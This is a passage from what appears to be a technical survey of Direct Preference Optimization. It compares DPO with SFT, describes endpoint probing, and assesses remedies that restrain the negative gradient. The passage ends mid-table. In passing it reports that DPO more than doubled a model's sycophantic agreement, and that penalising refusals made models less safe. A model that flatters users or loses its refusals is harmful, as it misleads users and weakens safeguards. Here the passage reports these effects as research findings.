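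Razin and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both sampled their pairs only once, before DPO, so their experiments lacked a safeguard that online training has. If a model starts to comply with unsafe requests during online training, some of its new samples will be harmful answers, and a judge can mark them as rejected. A fixed set of refusals can't provide that correction, even if the model wrote them all.

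## Does the negative gradient help, or would SFT on chosen responses do as well?

The negative half of the DPO gradient causes most of the problems described so far, so developers need a reason to keep it. The most direct test of whether it helps is to train two copies of a model on the same chosen responses y+, one with SFT and one with DPO. DPO usually does better, but its advantage depends heavily on whether y+ is good enough to imitate.

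### The baseline from 2023

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on the chosen responses, which they called Preferred-FT. For summarisation, they trained the same GPT-J model, which had already been through SFT, with Preferred-FT, DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. Preferred-FT did not significantly improve on the starting model.

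This is not surprising, because the chosen summaries came from a model much like the one being trained. The better of two such samples is only slightly better than a typical one, so there was little to gain from imitating it. The dialogue task wasn't a clean comparison, because DPO started from the Preferred-FT model and so had an extra stage of training.

### How DPO can go beyond the chosen responses

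A formula in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps explain the difference. Suppose that the chosen responses to a prompt follow a distribution π+ and the rejected ones independently follow π−. With unlimited data, SFT on the chosen responses ends at π+. The minimum of the DPO loss is instead at

π(y | x) ∝ πref(y | x) · ( π+(y | x) / π−(y | x) )^(1/β)

For example, suppose 60% of chosen responses are polite, compared with 40% of rejected ones and 50% of the reference model's. SFT would produce a model that is polite 60% of the time. With DPO at β = 0.1, the odds of a polite response would be 2.25¹⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. DPO exaggerates whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones. The two methods agree if β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model.

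The paper argues that one can't reasonably expect a model to become much better than its chosen responses. But under the paper's own formula, this seems possible at the usual values of β, if the difference between the two distributions reflects quality.

### Learning from weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tests this possibility with chosen responses that are no better than what the model already writes. In one experiment, the responses differed only in the number of sections with bold headings.

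| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 3 | 6.1 |

DPO increased the number of sections far beyond anything in the data, and the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. This is also a warning, since nobody would want such answers. (SFT on nine-section answers overshot too, so SFT doesn't always imitate exactly.)

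The other experiments used ordinary responses. In the first two rows below, models weaker than the one being trained wrote the chosen responses. In the third, the model being trained wrote the chosen responses and a smaller model wrote the rejected ones. Scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Model | Source of y+ | Before | SFT on y+ | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
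| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Itself | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

Most of DPO's lead over SFT in this table comes from SFT lowering scores. DPO gained only 0.4 to 1.2 points compared with no further training. The gain was much larger for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had no previous preference training. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4 when DPO trained it to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, even though the larger Qwen model itself averaged only 57.5.

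DPO with the 3B model's responses as the chosen responses gained more than SFT on responses from a 72B model. The comparison somewhat favours DPO, because DPO's score is the best over several sources of rejected responses, and because the model had already been through SFT on strong responses, which leaves less for further SFT to add.

*Olmo 3* reports the same pattern. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered the model's scores, while DPO on the pairs raised them. Reinforcement learning also improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT.

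*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also proves a result for logistic regression, in which a student model learns to prefer one teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's. The average update points in the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's. This difference points partly towards the truth, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The student improves if the teachers' errors don't reinforce its own and training stops in time. However, the proof doesn't show that preference training beats SFT. If the errors are completely unrelated and the stronger teacher is better than chance, a little SFT on its labels would also improve the student.

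The contrast can also amplify unintended traits. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the 7B Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during the DPO stage. Training only on the pairs from a large and a small Qwen model led to a higher rate than training only on the GPT-judged pairs.

### Strong chosen responses narrow the gap

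SFT does much better if the chosen responses are good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also starts from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and uses a reward model to rank five responses per prompt as best, high, medium, low and worst. The table shows results for UltraFeedback prompts, using the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
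| None | 12.7 | 76.8 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| SFT on best | 35.8 | 79.5 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| DPO, best over high | 33.6 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 |
| DPO, low over worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| DPO, best over fresh samples | 37.6 | 79.7 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 |

Averaged over the five benchmarks, SFT achieves almost three quarters of the gain from the strongest fixed DPO dataset, and nearly all of it on AlpacaEval 2. The rejected responses contribute more on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA, where DPO leads by 3 to 5 points.

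The paper concludes that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. Replacing low-quality chosen responses with the best ones raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while replacing high-quality rejected responses with the worst ones raised it by only 2.9. Better chosen responses also widen the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, so the researchers tested the two effects separately. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

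*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* seems to contradict this. It reports that the quality of y+ hardly matters once y+ is as good as the model's own answers, and that the size of the gap matters up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale. The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of the disagreement. Improving the chosen responses helped most on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers, but added only about one point on GSM8K and IFEval. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* averages over 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or code. A wide gap and excellent responses don't guarantee an improvement. Training Tülu with DPO to prefer a 72B model's responses over those of a 32B or 14B model made it worse, perhaps because this lowered the probability of both responses.

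### When DPO nearly becomes SFT

The last row of the table tests a prediction. If the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are samples from the current model, the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

(β/2) · ∇( SFT loss on y+ + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ πref) )

If the weight were constant, pushes against the model's own samples would cancel out on average, as in the previous section. But the DPO weight is slightly larger for samples that have become more likely than they were under the reference model, so the negative half of the gradient acts on average as a mild penalty for moving away from the reference. If β = 0.1, this penalty has a coefficient of 0.05 relative to the SFT loss.

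SFT and this form of DPO did indeed perform similarly on all five benchmarks. This suggests that rejected responses are useful mainly when they differ systematically from what the model writes, or when a judge has picked them out as bad. In the coding experiments of Cai and colleagues, too, DPO beat further SFT on y+ when the rejected responses came from smaller models, but usually not when they were the model's own mistakes.

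### Varying the strength of the negative half

SFT lacks the DPO weight as well as the negative gradient. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) keep the sigmoid and multiply the rejected response's part of the margin by a factor γ. With γ = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and with γ = 0 the rejected response has no effect.

Held-out accuracy stopped at 66% with γ = 0 but reached about 99% with γ = 0.25. Strengthening the negative half of the gradient further gave less reliable results. On 50 hard examples, accuracy was 91% with γ = 0.25, 97% with 0.5 and 87% with 0.75. Across runs of ordinary DPO on those examples, it ranged from 82% to 98%. For Mistral-7B, accuracy fell steadily from 98% to 83% as γ rose from 0.25 to 1.

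Xu and colleagues explain the plateau with a model that has only two possible responses. If p is the probability of y−, it falls at these rates per unit of learning rate:

2p²(1 − p) under SFT on y+, and 2βw · p(1 − p) under DPO

With β = 0.1 and a weight of 0.5, SFT lowers p faster when p is above 0.05. At p = 0.001, DPO lowers it 50 times as fast as SFT does. An explicit negative term therefore matters most for responses that are already fairly unlikely.

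But these accuracies may overstate the practical benefit. On GSM8K, accuracy was 100% for every γ above zero, which suggests that it mainly reflects how well a model separates the two responses, which the negative half directly trains. The difference is much smaller on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions. After training on UltraFeedback, three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters scored 65.1%, 60.6% and 71.9% with DPO, and 63.1%, 59.8% and 70.3% with SFT.

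### Endpoint probing

Comparisons of finished models don't show what each half of the gradient contributed during training. In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a method called endpoint probing to measure this. They expanded the work in 2026 as *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*.

1. Train a model with DPO to the end, saving checkpoints.
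2. Have the final model answer a set of prompts that it wasn't trained on, always picking the most probable token. These answers are the endpoints.
3. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of the SFT loss on the endpoints, and the gradients of the two halves of the DPO loss.
4. Take the inner product of the endpoint gradient with each half's gradient.

A small gradient step on one half lowers the endpoint loss by about the learning rate times this inner product, so a positive score means that this half moves the model towards what it will eventually write. The scores add, so if the positive half scores 3 and the negative half scores −1, the full DPO loss scores 2.

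The endpoints are just where the model ended up, so a positive score doesn't mean that a half is improving the model. The scores also describe plain gradient steps, whereas training used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales updates.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, trained with DPO on UltraFeedback after an SFT stage on other data. The endpoint prompts were held-out prompts from UltraFeedback and related but different prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset.

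The full DPO loss moved the models towards the endpoints throughout training. On the UltraFeedback prompts, the positive half caused most of this movement. On the helpfulness prompts, the positive half moved the models towards the endpoints early in training, while the negative half moved them away. Later, the two halves switched roles. For Qwen3-1.7B, this reversal happened between steps 120 and 150. The reversal also occurred when the researchers sampled the endpoint answers at random, and in online DPO, where the model wrote new pairs during training.

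The overshoot described above may explain why the positive half changes late, even though it always pushes towards the same chosen responses. If DPO carries a model past its chosen responses, the positive half starts to hold it back. In the example with bold headings, SFT on answers with three sections would pull back a model that writes 20 sections per answer and is on its way to 81.

### Removing one half

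If one half of the gradient pulls the model away from its endpoints, removing that half could help or harm. Wang and colleagues tested this in both phases of training. They first trained from the SFT model with only the positive half, up to step 3,000 for Pythia and step 120 for Qwen. They also continued training from a late DPO checkpoint with only the negative half. Both changes lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval, which suggests that the opposing half is a useful restraint.

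The first test is more relevant to whether SFT would do as well. Both runs used the same chosen responses, starting model and formula for the weight, and DPO did better when the gradient also pushed against the rejected responses. The second test is less informative because training with only the negative half tends to become unstable anyway. The researchers didn't rescale the remaining half in either test, so changes in the total strength of the update may also have affected the results.

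### Controlled DPO

The switch in roles suggested a schedule. Controlled DPO minimises

2(1 − λ) · (positive half) + 2λ · (negative half)

where λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. With λ fixed at 1/2, this is ordinary DPO. The schedule for Qwen3-1.7B used only the positive half for the first 100 steps, then shifted linearly until only the negative half remained at step 200. For Llama3-8B, the shift ran from step 20 to step 60.

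Averaged over three runs, controlled DPO beat ordinary DPO for all three models tested. The researchers chose the schedule using separate validation prompts, but other schedules also worked well. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-5.5.

| Model | Ordinary DPO | Controlled DPO, alternative schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.1% | 83.6% to 87.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 67.1% | 69.5% to 77.5% |

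These are large gains for a simple change, but the win rates are not corrected for length, so longer answers could account for some of the improvement.

The gains are also hard to reconcile with the removal tests, because controlled DPO begins by dropping the negative half at the same stage where dropping it lowered win rates. But those win rates were measured right after the positive-only phase, whereas controlled DPO then adds the negative half, so later training may make up for an early loss. Another difference is that controlled DPO doubles the strength of the half it keeps. Training on the positive half alone to the end, with its own tuned learning rate, would show how much the final result depends on the negative half.

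### Does squeezing describe a whole training run?

Wang and colleagues object that analyzing single updates is not enough. The squeezing effect describes where probability goes after one negative step, but not whether thousands of these steps keep moving a model in a consistent direction. Their probes show that the effect of the negative half of the gradient on the endpoints can change sign during a run, even though the update rule stays the same.

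This does limit what the proofs by Ren and Sutherland establish. But their measurements over many epochs of DPO and their experiment with SFT on both responses still suggest that squeezing matters over whole training runs.

Squeezing may partly explain the switch on the helpfulness prompts. Early in training, a model's most probable answers are still those of the SFT model, so squeezing would reinforce these and move the model away from its eventual answers. Near the end, its most probable answers are close to the endpoints, so squeezing would reinforce the endpoints. This wouldn't explain why the negative half played such a small role on the UltraFeedback prompts, where the direct push against similar rejected responses may matter more. Endpoint probing can't settle this, because it measures how probable whole answers become without tracing which tokens lost that probability.

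### Negative updates in reinforcement learning

PPO and GRPO also combine positive and negative updates, but they use newly sampled responses. GRPO, for example, samples several responses to a prompt and computes each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

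Wang and colleagues found that, for both methods, the positive half moved the model towards its endpoints and the negative half moved it away throughout training. In PPO the two halves nearly cancelled, although neither was small. The researchers suggest that negative updates keep the model exploring alternatives.

Part of this pattern may come from the sampling method. The PPO runs excluded the least likely tokens, which makes samples more like the model's most probable answers, the endpoints. Raising the probability of any such sample would tend to support the endpoints, and lowering it would tend to oppose them, whatever the sample's quality. Sampling can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO showed the same pattern on a function-calling task with the standard sampling temperature of 1.

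The researchers also adjusted the strength of the negative half in PPO and GRPO, and reported gains in every setting. At least one of these gains is doubtful evidence that the adjustment helps, because the schedule selected for function calling weakened the negative half by at most 0.1%, which is too little to matter.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics by penalizing only their incorrect answers. This often matched PPO and GRPO, and it improved the chance of finding a correct answer in up to 256 attempts. Training only on correct answers raised accuracy on the first attempt but reduced diversity. The negative gradient probably does less harm here than in off-policy DPO because the model's own wrong answers consist mostly of likely tokens, which limits squeezing.

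Some problems remain even with on-policy sampling. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), Deng, Ren and colleagues report that the probability of correct responses can rise only slightly, or even fall, during GRPO. They attribute this to the penalty on incorrect responses that share much of their content with correct ones, and lessen the effect by weakening the penalty on the tokens responsible.

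Useful negative examples also don't have to come from the model itself. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies distillation, where a student model learns from a stronger teacher's probabilities for each token. The student normally writes the text, but when a weaker model wrote it instead, the average mathematics score of a Qwen3-1.7B student rose from 48.3 to 56.3. Unlike DPO, this method lowers the probability of only those tokens that the teacher considers less likely than the student does, so the good parts of a weak answer can still become more likely.

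## Which changes to the method restrain the negative gradient?

Most remedies keep the push against y− but change how strong it is compared with the push towards y+. Let a and b be the strengths of the pushes towards y+ and against y−, as multiples of their strength in ordinary DPO. The earlier formulas for a small step then become, in units of ηβw,

change in log π(y+) ≈ a‖g+‖² − b⟨g+, g−⟩

change in log π(y−) ≈ a⟨g+, g−⟩ − b‖g−‖²

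Now y+ loses probability only if ⟨g+, g−⟩ > (a/b)‖g+‖². A developer can prevent this by raising a or lowering b. The table applies both changes to an earlier example, with gradient lengths of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6.

| Update | a | b | Change in log π(y+) | Change in log π(y−) | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −2.8 | +2.6 |
| Stronger positive half | 2 | 1 | +0.8 | −1.6 | +2.4 |
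| Weaker negative half | 1 | 0.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| No negative half | 1 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Both changes make y+ more likely, but the gap grows more slowly. Without the negative half, y− gains even more than y+.

### Adding an SFT term

Pal and colleagues, who linked falling probabilities to nearly identical responses, proposed a remedy called DPO-Positive in 2024. It adds a likelihood term for y+ to the loss, to keep the probability of y+ from falling. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used the ordinary SFT loss for this purpose, averaged over the n tokens of y+:

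loss = DPO loss − (α/n) · log π(y+ | x)

The SFT term adds α/n to the strength of the push towards y+, so a becomes 1 + α/(nβw). With α = 1, β = 0.1 and a 200-token response, a is 1.1 at the start of training and rises to 6 once the DPO weight w has fallen to 0.01. The SFT term matters most late in training, when the DPO gradient is weak.

Pang and colleagues tested the loss by training Llama-2-70B-chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model wrote 30 solutions per problem, and each pair matched a correct solution with an incorrect one. The table shows accuracy after one round of training.

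| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1% |

The combined loss beat both of its parts, so the negative half was useful here once something kept the probability of y+ from falling. Running SFT before DPO didn't have the same effect. The log-probability of y+ rose with the combined loss but fell during ordinary DPO, most clearly after the SFT stage. Three more rounds with new solutions raised accuracy to 81.6%.

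*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports log-probabilities from training with and without an SFT term. At one point in training, the chosen and rejected responses had log-probabilities of −126 and −222 with the term, and −166 and −350 without it. With the term, the log-probability of y+ was 40 nats higher, but the gap between the two responses was 88 nats smaller.

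An SFT term protects only the responses it trains on. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, adding this term prevented the loss of refusals less effectively than filtering the data by CHES score. This is probably because the term raises the probability of one refusal per prompt, while the push against y− lowers the probability of many similar refusals. Filtering removes the pairs that cause this drop.

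### Scaling down the rejected half

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the implicit reward of y− by a factor f, usually between 0.5 and 1:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y+ | x) / πref(y+ | x) ) − f · β log( π(y− | x) / πref(y− | x) ) )

This change, which sets b to f, is the same one Xu and colleagues later studied with their factor γ. Yang and colleagues prove that, compared with DPO, one step changes log π(y+) by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f)⟨g+, g−⟩. It also changes their smoothed measure of how well the model separates the pair by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f)(⟨g+, g−⟩ − ‖g−‖²). For an SFT-trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, the first amount was positive for 71% of pairs and the second was negative for 82%. For most pairs, then, a smaller f leaves y+ more probable than DPO would but separates the pair less. For the roughly 29% of pairs where the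 first amount was not positive, a smaller f makes the probability of y+ rise less.

The ordinary DPO loss doesn't change when both log-probabilities fall by the same amount, as two rows of the worked example on the DPO gradient showed. With the factor f below 1, such a fall reduces the term inside the sigmoid and so raises the loss. The table gives that term for the same two rows, with β = 0.1.

| f | y+ up 2 nats, y− down 5 | y+ down 8 nats, y− down 15 |
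|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.575 | 0.325 |
| 0.95 | 0.675 | 0.625 |
| 1 (DPO) | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1.05 | 0.725 | 0.775 |

With f above 1, the loss favours making both responses less likely. That probably explains why Llama-3-8B soon produced unreadable text when Yang and colleagues set f to 1.05.

It may also explain why small reductions in f have large effects. With f = 0.95, the model's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. (Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that mean was about 0.22 instead of 0.05.) The lower perplexity confirms that the method raises the probability of y+, but it isn't separate evidence of better answers.

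The benefit to answer quality is less clear. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o graded answers from 1 to 10, Llama-3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO and 6.74 with the best fixed factor, f = 0.9. For Qwen2-7B, none of the ten fixed factors beat DPO's 6.88, though one tied. Qwen2-7B's best score, 7.04, came from raising f from 0.95 to 1 during training, a much milder version of the schedule in controlled DPO. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings per model, so the best one would probably look somewhat better than DPO by chance alone. Strong reductions clearly hurt. With f = 0.5, Llama-3-8B scored 6.12 and Qwen2-7B scored 6.15.

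In comparisons judged by a language model, DPO-Shift's answers also usually beat DPO's when f was close to 1. But the judge's instructions said to consider how close each answer was to a reference answer from the dataset, which favours a method designed to keep the chosen responses likely.

### Gating the push on unlikely responses

A fixed factor weakens the push against every rejected response, including those that are still likely. Mouiche and Bahi instead make the factor depend on how likely y− currently is. Their loss has the same form as DPO-Shift's, with f replaced by

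gate = σ( 50 · (q − 0.1) )

where q is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in y−. The gate is 0.99 when q is 0.2, 0.5 when q is 0.1 and 0.08 when q is 0.05. It never falls below 0.007. A second version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities instead of the mean, with a threshold of 0.005, and never falls below 0.44. In both versions, the program treats the gate as a constant during differentiation, so training can't lower the loss by manipulating it.

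The gate is meant to prevent squeezing, which is worst when the rejected response y− is already very unlikely. Zhang, Cai and colleagues applied the same principle in their vision-language experiments by weakening the gradient's push against rejected responses.

The gate also sits inside the sigmoid, so it can increase the weight that multiplies both pushes. Suppose y+ has its original probability, y− has fallen by 46 nats and β is 0.1. The DPO weight is then 0.01. If the gate is 0.1, the term inside the sigmoid is 0.46 instead of 4.6, and the weight is 0.39. The push towards y+ is therefore 39 times as strong as in DPO. The push against y− is a tenth of that, but still almost four times as strong as in DPO. The gate reliably weakens the push against y− relative to the push towards y+, but not relative to DPO. Mouiche and Bahi describe the stronger push towards y+ as a second benefit.

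The main test used Pythia-410M and about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The table shows changes in average log-probability relative to the SFT model. Unrelated texts include answers to other prompts and scrambled words.

| Method | y+ | Gap between y+ and y− | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | +14.5 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | +14.8 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | +8.5 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | +7.8 | −3.0 |
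| Gated DPO, mean | +1.2 | +8.5 | −1.4 |
| Gated DPO, tenth percentile | +1.3 | +8.9 | −3.9 |

Gating almost eliminated the damage to unrelated texts but shrank the gap by about 40%. Cal-DPO, an older method that pulls both implicit rewards towards fixed targets, did nearly as well without a gate. DPO-Shift barely helped, unlike in its original tests. The model here was much smaller and trained for five or six epochs instead of one, which may explain the difference. SFT on both responses before DPO didn't help y+ either.

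The size of these changes seems to vary between experiments. In a separate test of the threshold, with the same model and amount of training, the log-probability of y+ fell by only 4.8 nats under DPO and rose by 3.5 with the first gate. The direction is more reliable, since y+ rose with gating in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. However, LLaMA-7B had little or no decline to correct, since DPO changed y+ by −0.06 on one dataset and +1.13 on the other.

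The gate would also have little effect on some data. In Cai and colleagues' coding experiments, even wrong answers from a much smaller model had a geometric mean probability of 0.67 under the trained model, so the gate would start at almost exactly 1.

Evidence about the quality of the answers is limited, and Mouiche and Bahi rightly call their comparison a pilot. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers from gated and ungated models on 30 prompts and chose the one closer in meaning to a reference. The gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time. Each comparison was run twice, but neither percentage is a possible share of 60 yes-or-no judgments, so either some judgments must be missing or the description is incomplete. Both kinds of model often wrote repetitive text.

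### Sparing useful tokens in the rejected response

Even a poor response usually contains much that is correct. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, try to weaken the push only on those parts. They replace the log ratio of y− with a weighted sum over its tokens:

v₁ · (log ratio of token 1) + v₂ · (log ratio of token 2) + …

To set the weights, they use the fact that the inner product ⟨g+, g−⟩ is a sum with one term for each token of y−. A large positive term means that pushing the token down would also make y+ less likely. For each token, they calculate such a term for the pair's own chosen response and another for the average chosen response in the dataset. The larger of the two is the token's score s, and

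v = σ( −s / largest absolute score in the response )

All weights therefore lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so no token gets its full DPO penalty. In one example, the rejected response wrongly calls an oxide strongly basic. The word "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong.

Computing gradients for every token over all parameters would take too much compute, so Dutulescu and colleagues compute them over a small set of adapter parameters attached to the SFT model. They also scale up the contributions of chosen tokens that the model already predicts well. The scores therefore only approximate the terms in the inner-product condition, and they stay fixed as the model changes. Computing the scores took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for one training run.

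The main test used the 7B Olmo 3 SFT model, about 209,000 of its official preference pairs and 11 benchmarks. The average score was 42.0 with GAW-PO and 41.0 with DPO. But GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high as DPO's, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

A second test used the same learning rate for DPO and GAW-PO and lowered β from 0.2 to 0.002. DPO did best near β = 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and reached 47.8 at 0.002. The table compares this result with those of simpler weights at the same β.

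| Token weights | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| From gradients | 47.8 | 75.4 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.7 | 62.4 |
| Random between 0 and 1 | 44.5 | 53.9 |
| From gradients, with two dataset-wide directions | 46.6 | 63.0 |

The second row is DPO-Shift with f = 0.489. It avoided most of the collapse, so much of the stability comes from weakening the whole rejected half. Choosing the tokens added 2.1 points on average, but more than half of that came from HumanEval+, a coding benchmark. The last row makes this gain harder to interpret. It uses two averages, each over a cluster of chosen responses, in place of the single dataset average. These weights also come from gradients, yet the HumanEval+ score is almost as low as with uniform weights. (With four or eight clusters, it was again about 75.6.)

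The good result at f = 0.489 also seems to conflict with the poor MT-Bench scores at f = 0.5, but those scores came from other models and data. MT-Bench also grades open-ended answers, whereas a program can check the answers on these 11 benchmarks. The best factor may well depend on β too, since a small β lets the model move much further from the reference.

### Changing how the optimiser computes the gradient

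Luo and colleagues leave the loss alone and compute its gradient at a slightly different point. Ordinary sharpness-aware minimization moves all parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. Luo and colleagues move only the last layer W, by

ρ · (gradient of the DPO loss with respect to W) / (length of that gradient)

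This adds only 2–3% to the training time, whereas the full method nearly doubles it.

Raising the loss on a rejected token makes that token slightly more likely, which takes probability from the top token. A gradient computed after this shift raises the top token less. In the four-token example with D rejected, shifting the logits by a distance of 0.1 reduces the upward push on A from 0.700 to 0.689. More generally, the method slows the growth of the residual most in the directions with the highest curvature, which drive the squeezing effect.

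In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the method raised the probability of y+, slowed the fall of y− and stopped the most confident responses from gaining probability. With GPT-5-mini as judge, it also raised Pythia-2.8B's win rate against the SFT model from 70.5% to 72.3% on Anthropic-HH and from 84.2% to 89.6% on TL;DR. For Mistral-7B, the Arena-Hard score rose from 19.0% to 23.1%, but the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose only from 13.1% to 13.9%.

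These gains depend on ρ, and the best value for Pythia was 10⁻⁴. With 10⁻⁵, the win rate against the SFT model on Anthropic-HH was 69.5%, below DPO's, and with 10⁻² it was 65.5%. It is also unclear whether squeezing explains the gains. If the feature vector has length 100, ρ = 10⁻⁴ moves the logits by only about 0.01, and the push on A falls from 0.700 to 0.699. Such small changes could add up over training, but five points seems a large gain to attribute to them.

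Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. For CHES filtering, they removed half of the pairs.

| Training | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO, sharpness-aware | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on filtered pairs | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Filtering again helped more than changing the training method, and combining the two helped most. The test used only 65 held-out prompts, so the second and third rows differ by just three answers. DPO also did far less damage here than in the original experiment, where the refusal rate dropped to 54.8%, so this problem was easier to fix.

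### A method that adds another negative gradient

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, added more negative gradient and reported better answers, which would be unexpected if the negative gradient needs restraint. The method, abbreviated DPOP but unrelated to DPO-Positive, penalises a third response, which the reference model writes by always picking its most probable next token.

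One version of the penalty is negative preference optimization (NPO), the unlearning method of Zhang and colleagues. Its loss is the DPO loss without the chosen response, rescaled:

NPO loss = −(2/β) · log σ( −β log( π(y | x) / πref(y | x) ) )

Differentiating this loss gives the self-limiting weight described earlier. With β = 0.1, the weight falls from 1 to 0.5 after the response's log-probability has fallen by 11 nats, and to 0.02 after it has fallen by 46. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and the method becomes plain gradient ascent. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that NPO removes unwanted text less forcefully than gradient ascent but harms the rest of the model less.

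NPO limits how far a response's probability can fall from its starting value, regardless of what that value was. A response that was already extremely unlikely therefore still gets the full push at first, and pushing down such a response causes squeezing. Mouiche and Bahi's gate instead depends on the current probability itself.

Sun's best results came from a related penalty called SimNPO, which drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. If this average is m, the weight is proportional to σ(βm + γ), where γ is a constant. The push therefore weakens as the response becomes unlikely in absolute terms. The complete loss is

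DPO loss + λ · max( 0, log π(y− | x) − log π(y+ | x) ) · penalty

The middle factor turns the penalty on only while y− is still more probable than y+. This condition compares total log-probabilities, so it depends heavily on response length. In the earlier example with a long chosen response at −290 and a short rejected one at −130, the factor is 160, although DPO has already given the pair a margin of 4. The penalty may therefore act mostly on prompts where the preferred answer is long.

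The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 41.8% |
| DPO with unlikelihood penalty | 41.4% |
| DPO with NPO penalty | 43.9% |
| DPO with SimNPO penalty | 46.4% |

For Gemma-2-9B, the win rate rose from 66.9% with DPO to 78.2% with SimNPO. Sun chose the reported settings by their scores on this same benchmark, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. The unlikelihood penalty also weakens as the tokens it penalizes become unlikely, but it didn't help, so a weight that shrinks this way isn't enough on its own.

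These gains are consistent with the argument that squeezing is harmful. The penalised response consists of the reference model's most probable tokens, and pushing those down spreads probability out, at least at first. The penalty may therefore offset some of the squeezing from y−, though Sun didn't measure token probabilities to check this. The results are evidence against the simpler rule that less negative gradient is always better.

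This method is risky because the model's most probable answer may be a good one. For an unsafe request, that answer is often a refusal, and in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO made models less safe by penalising refusals. Sun acknowledges that we need to find out when such responses deserve a penalty, and did not test safety or factual accuracy.

### Comparing the evidence

The studies measure different things, which makes it hard to rank the methods.

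| Method | Probabilities, compared with DPO | Tests of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT term | y+ higher, gap smaller | Mathematics, refusals |
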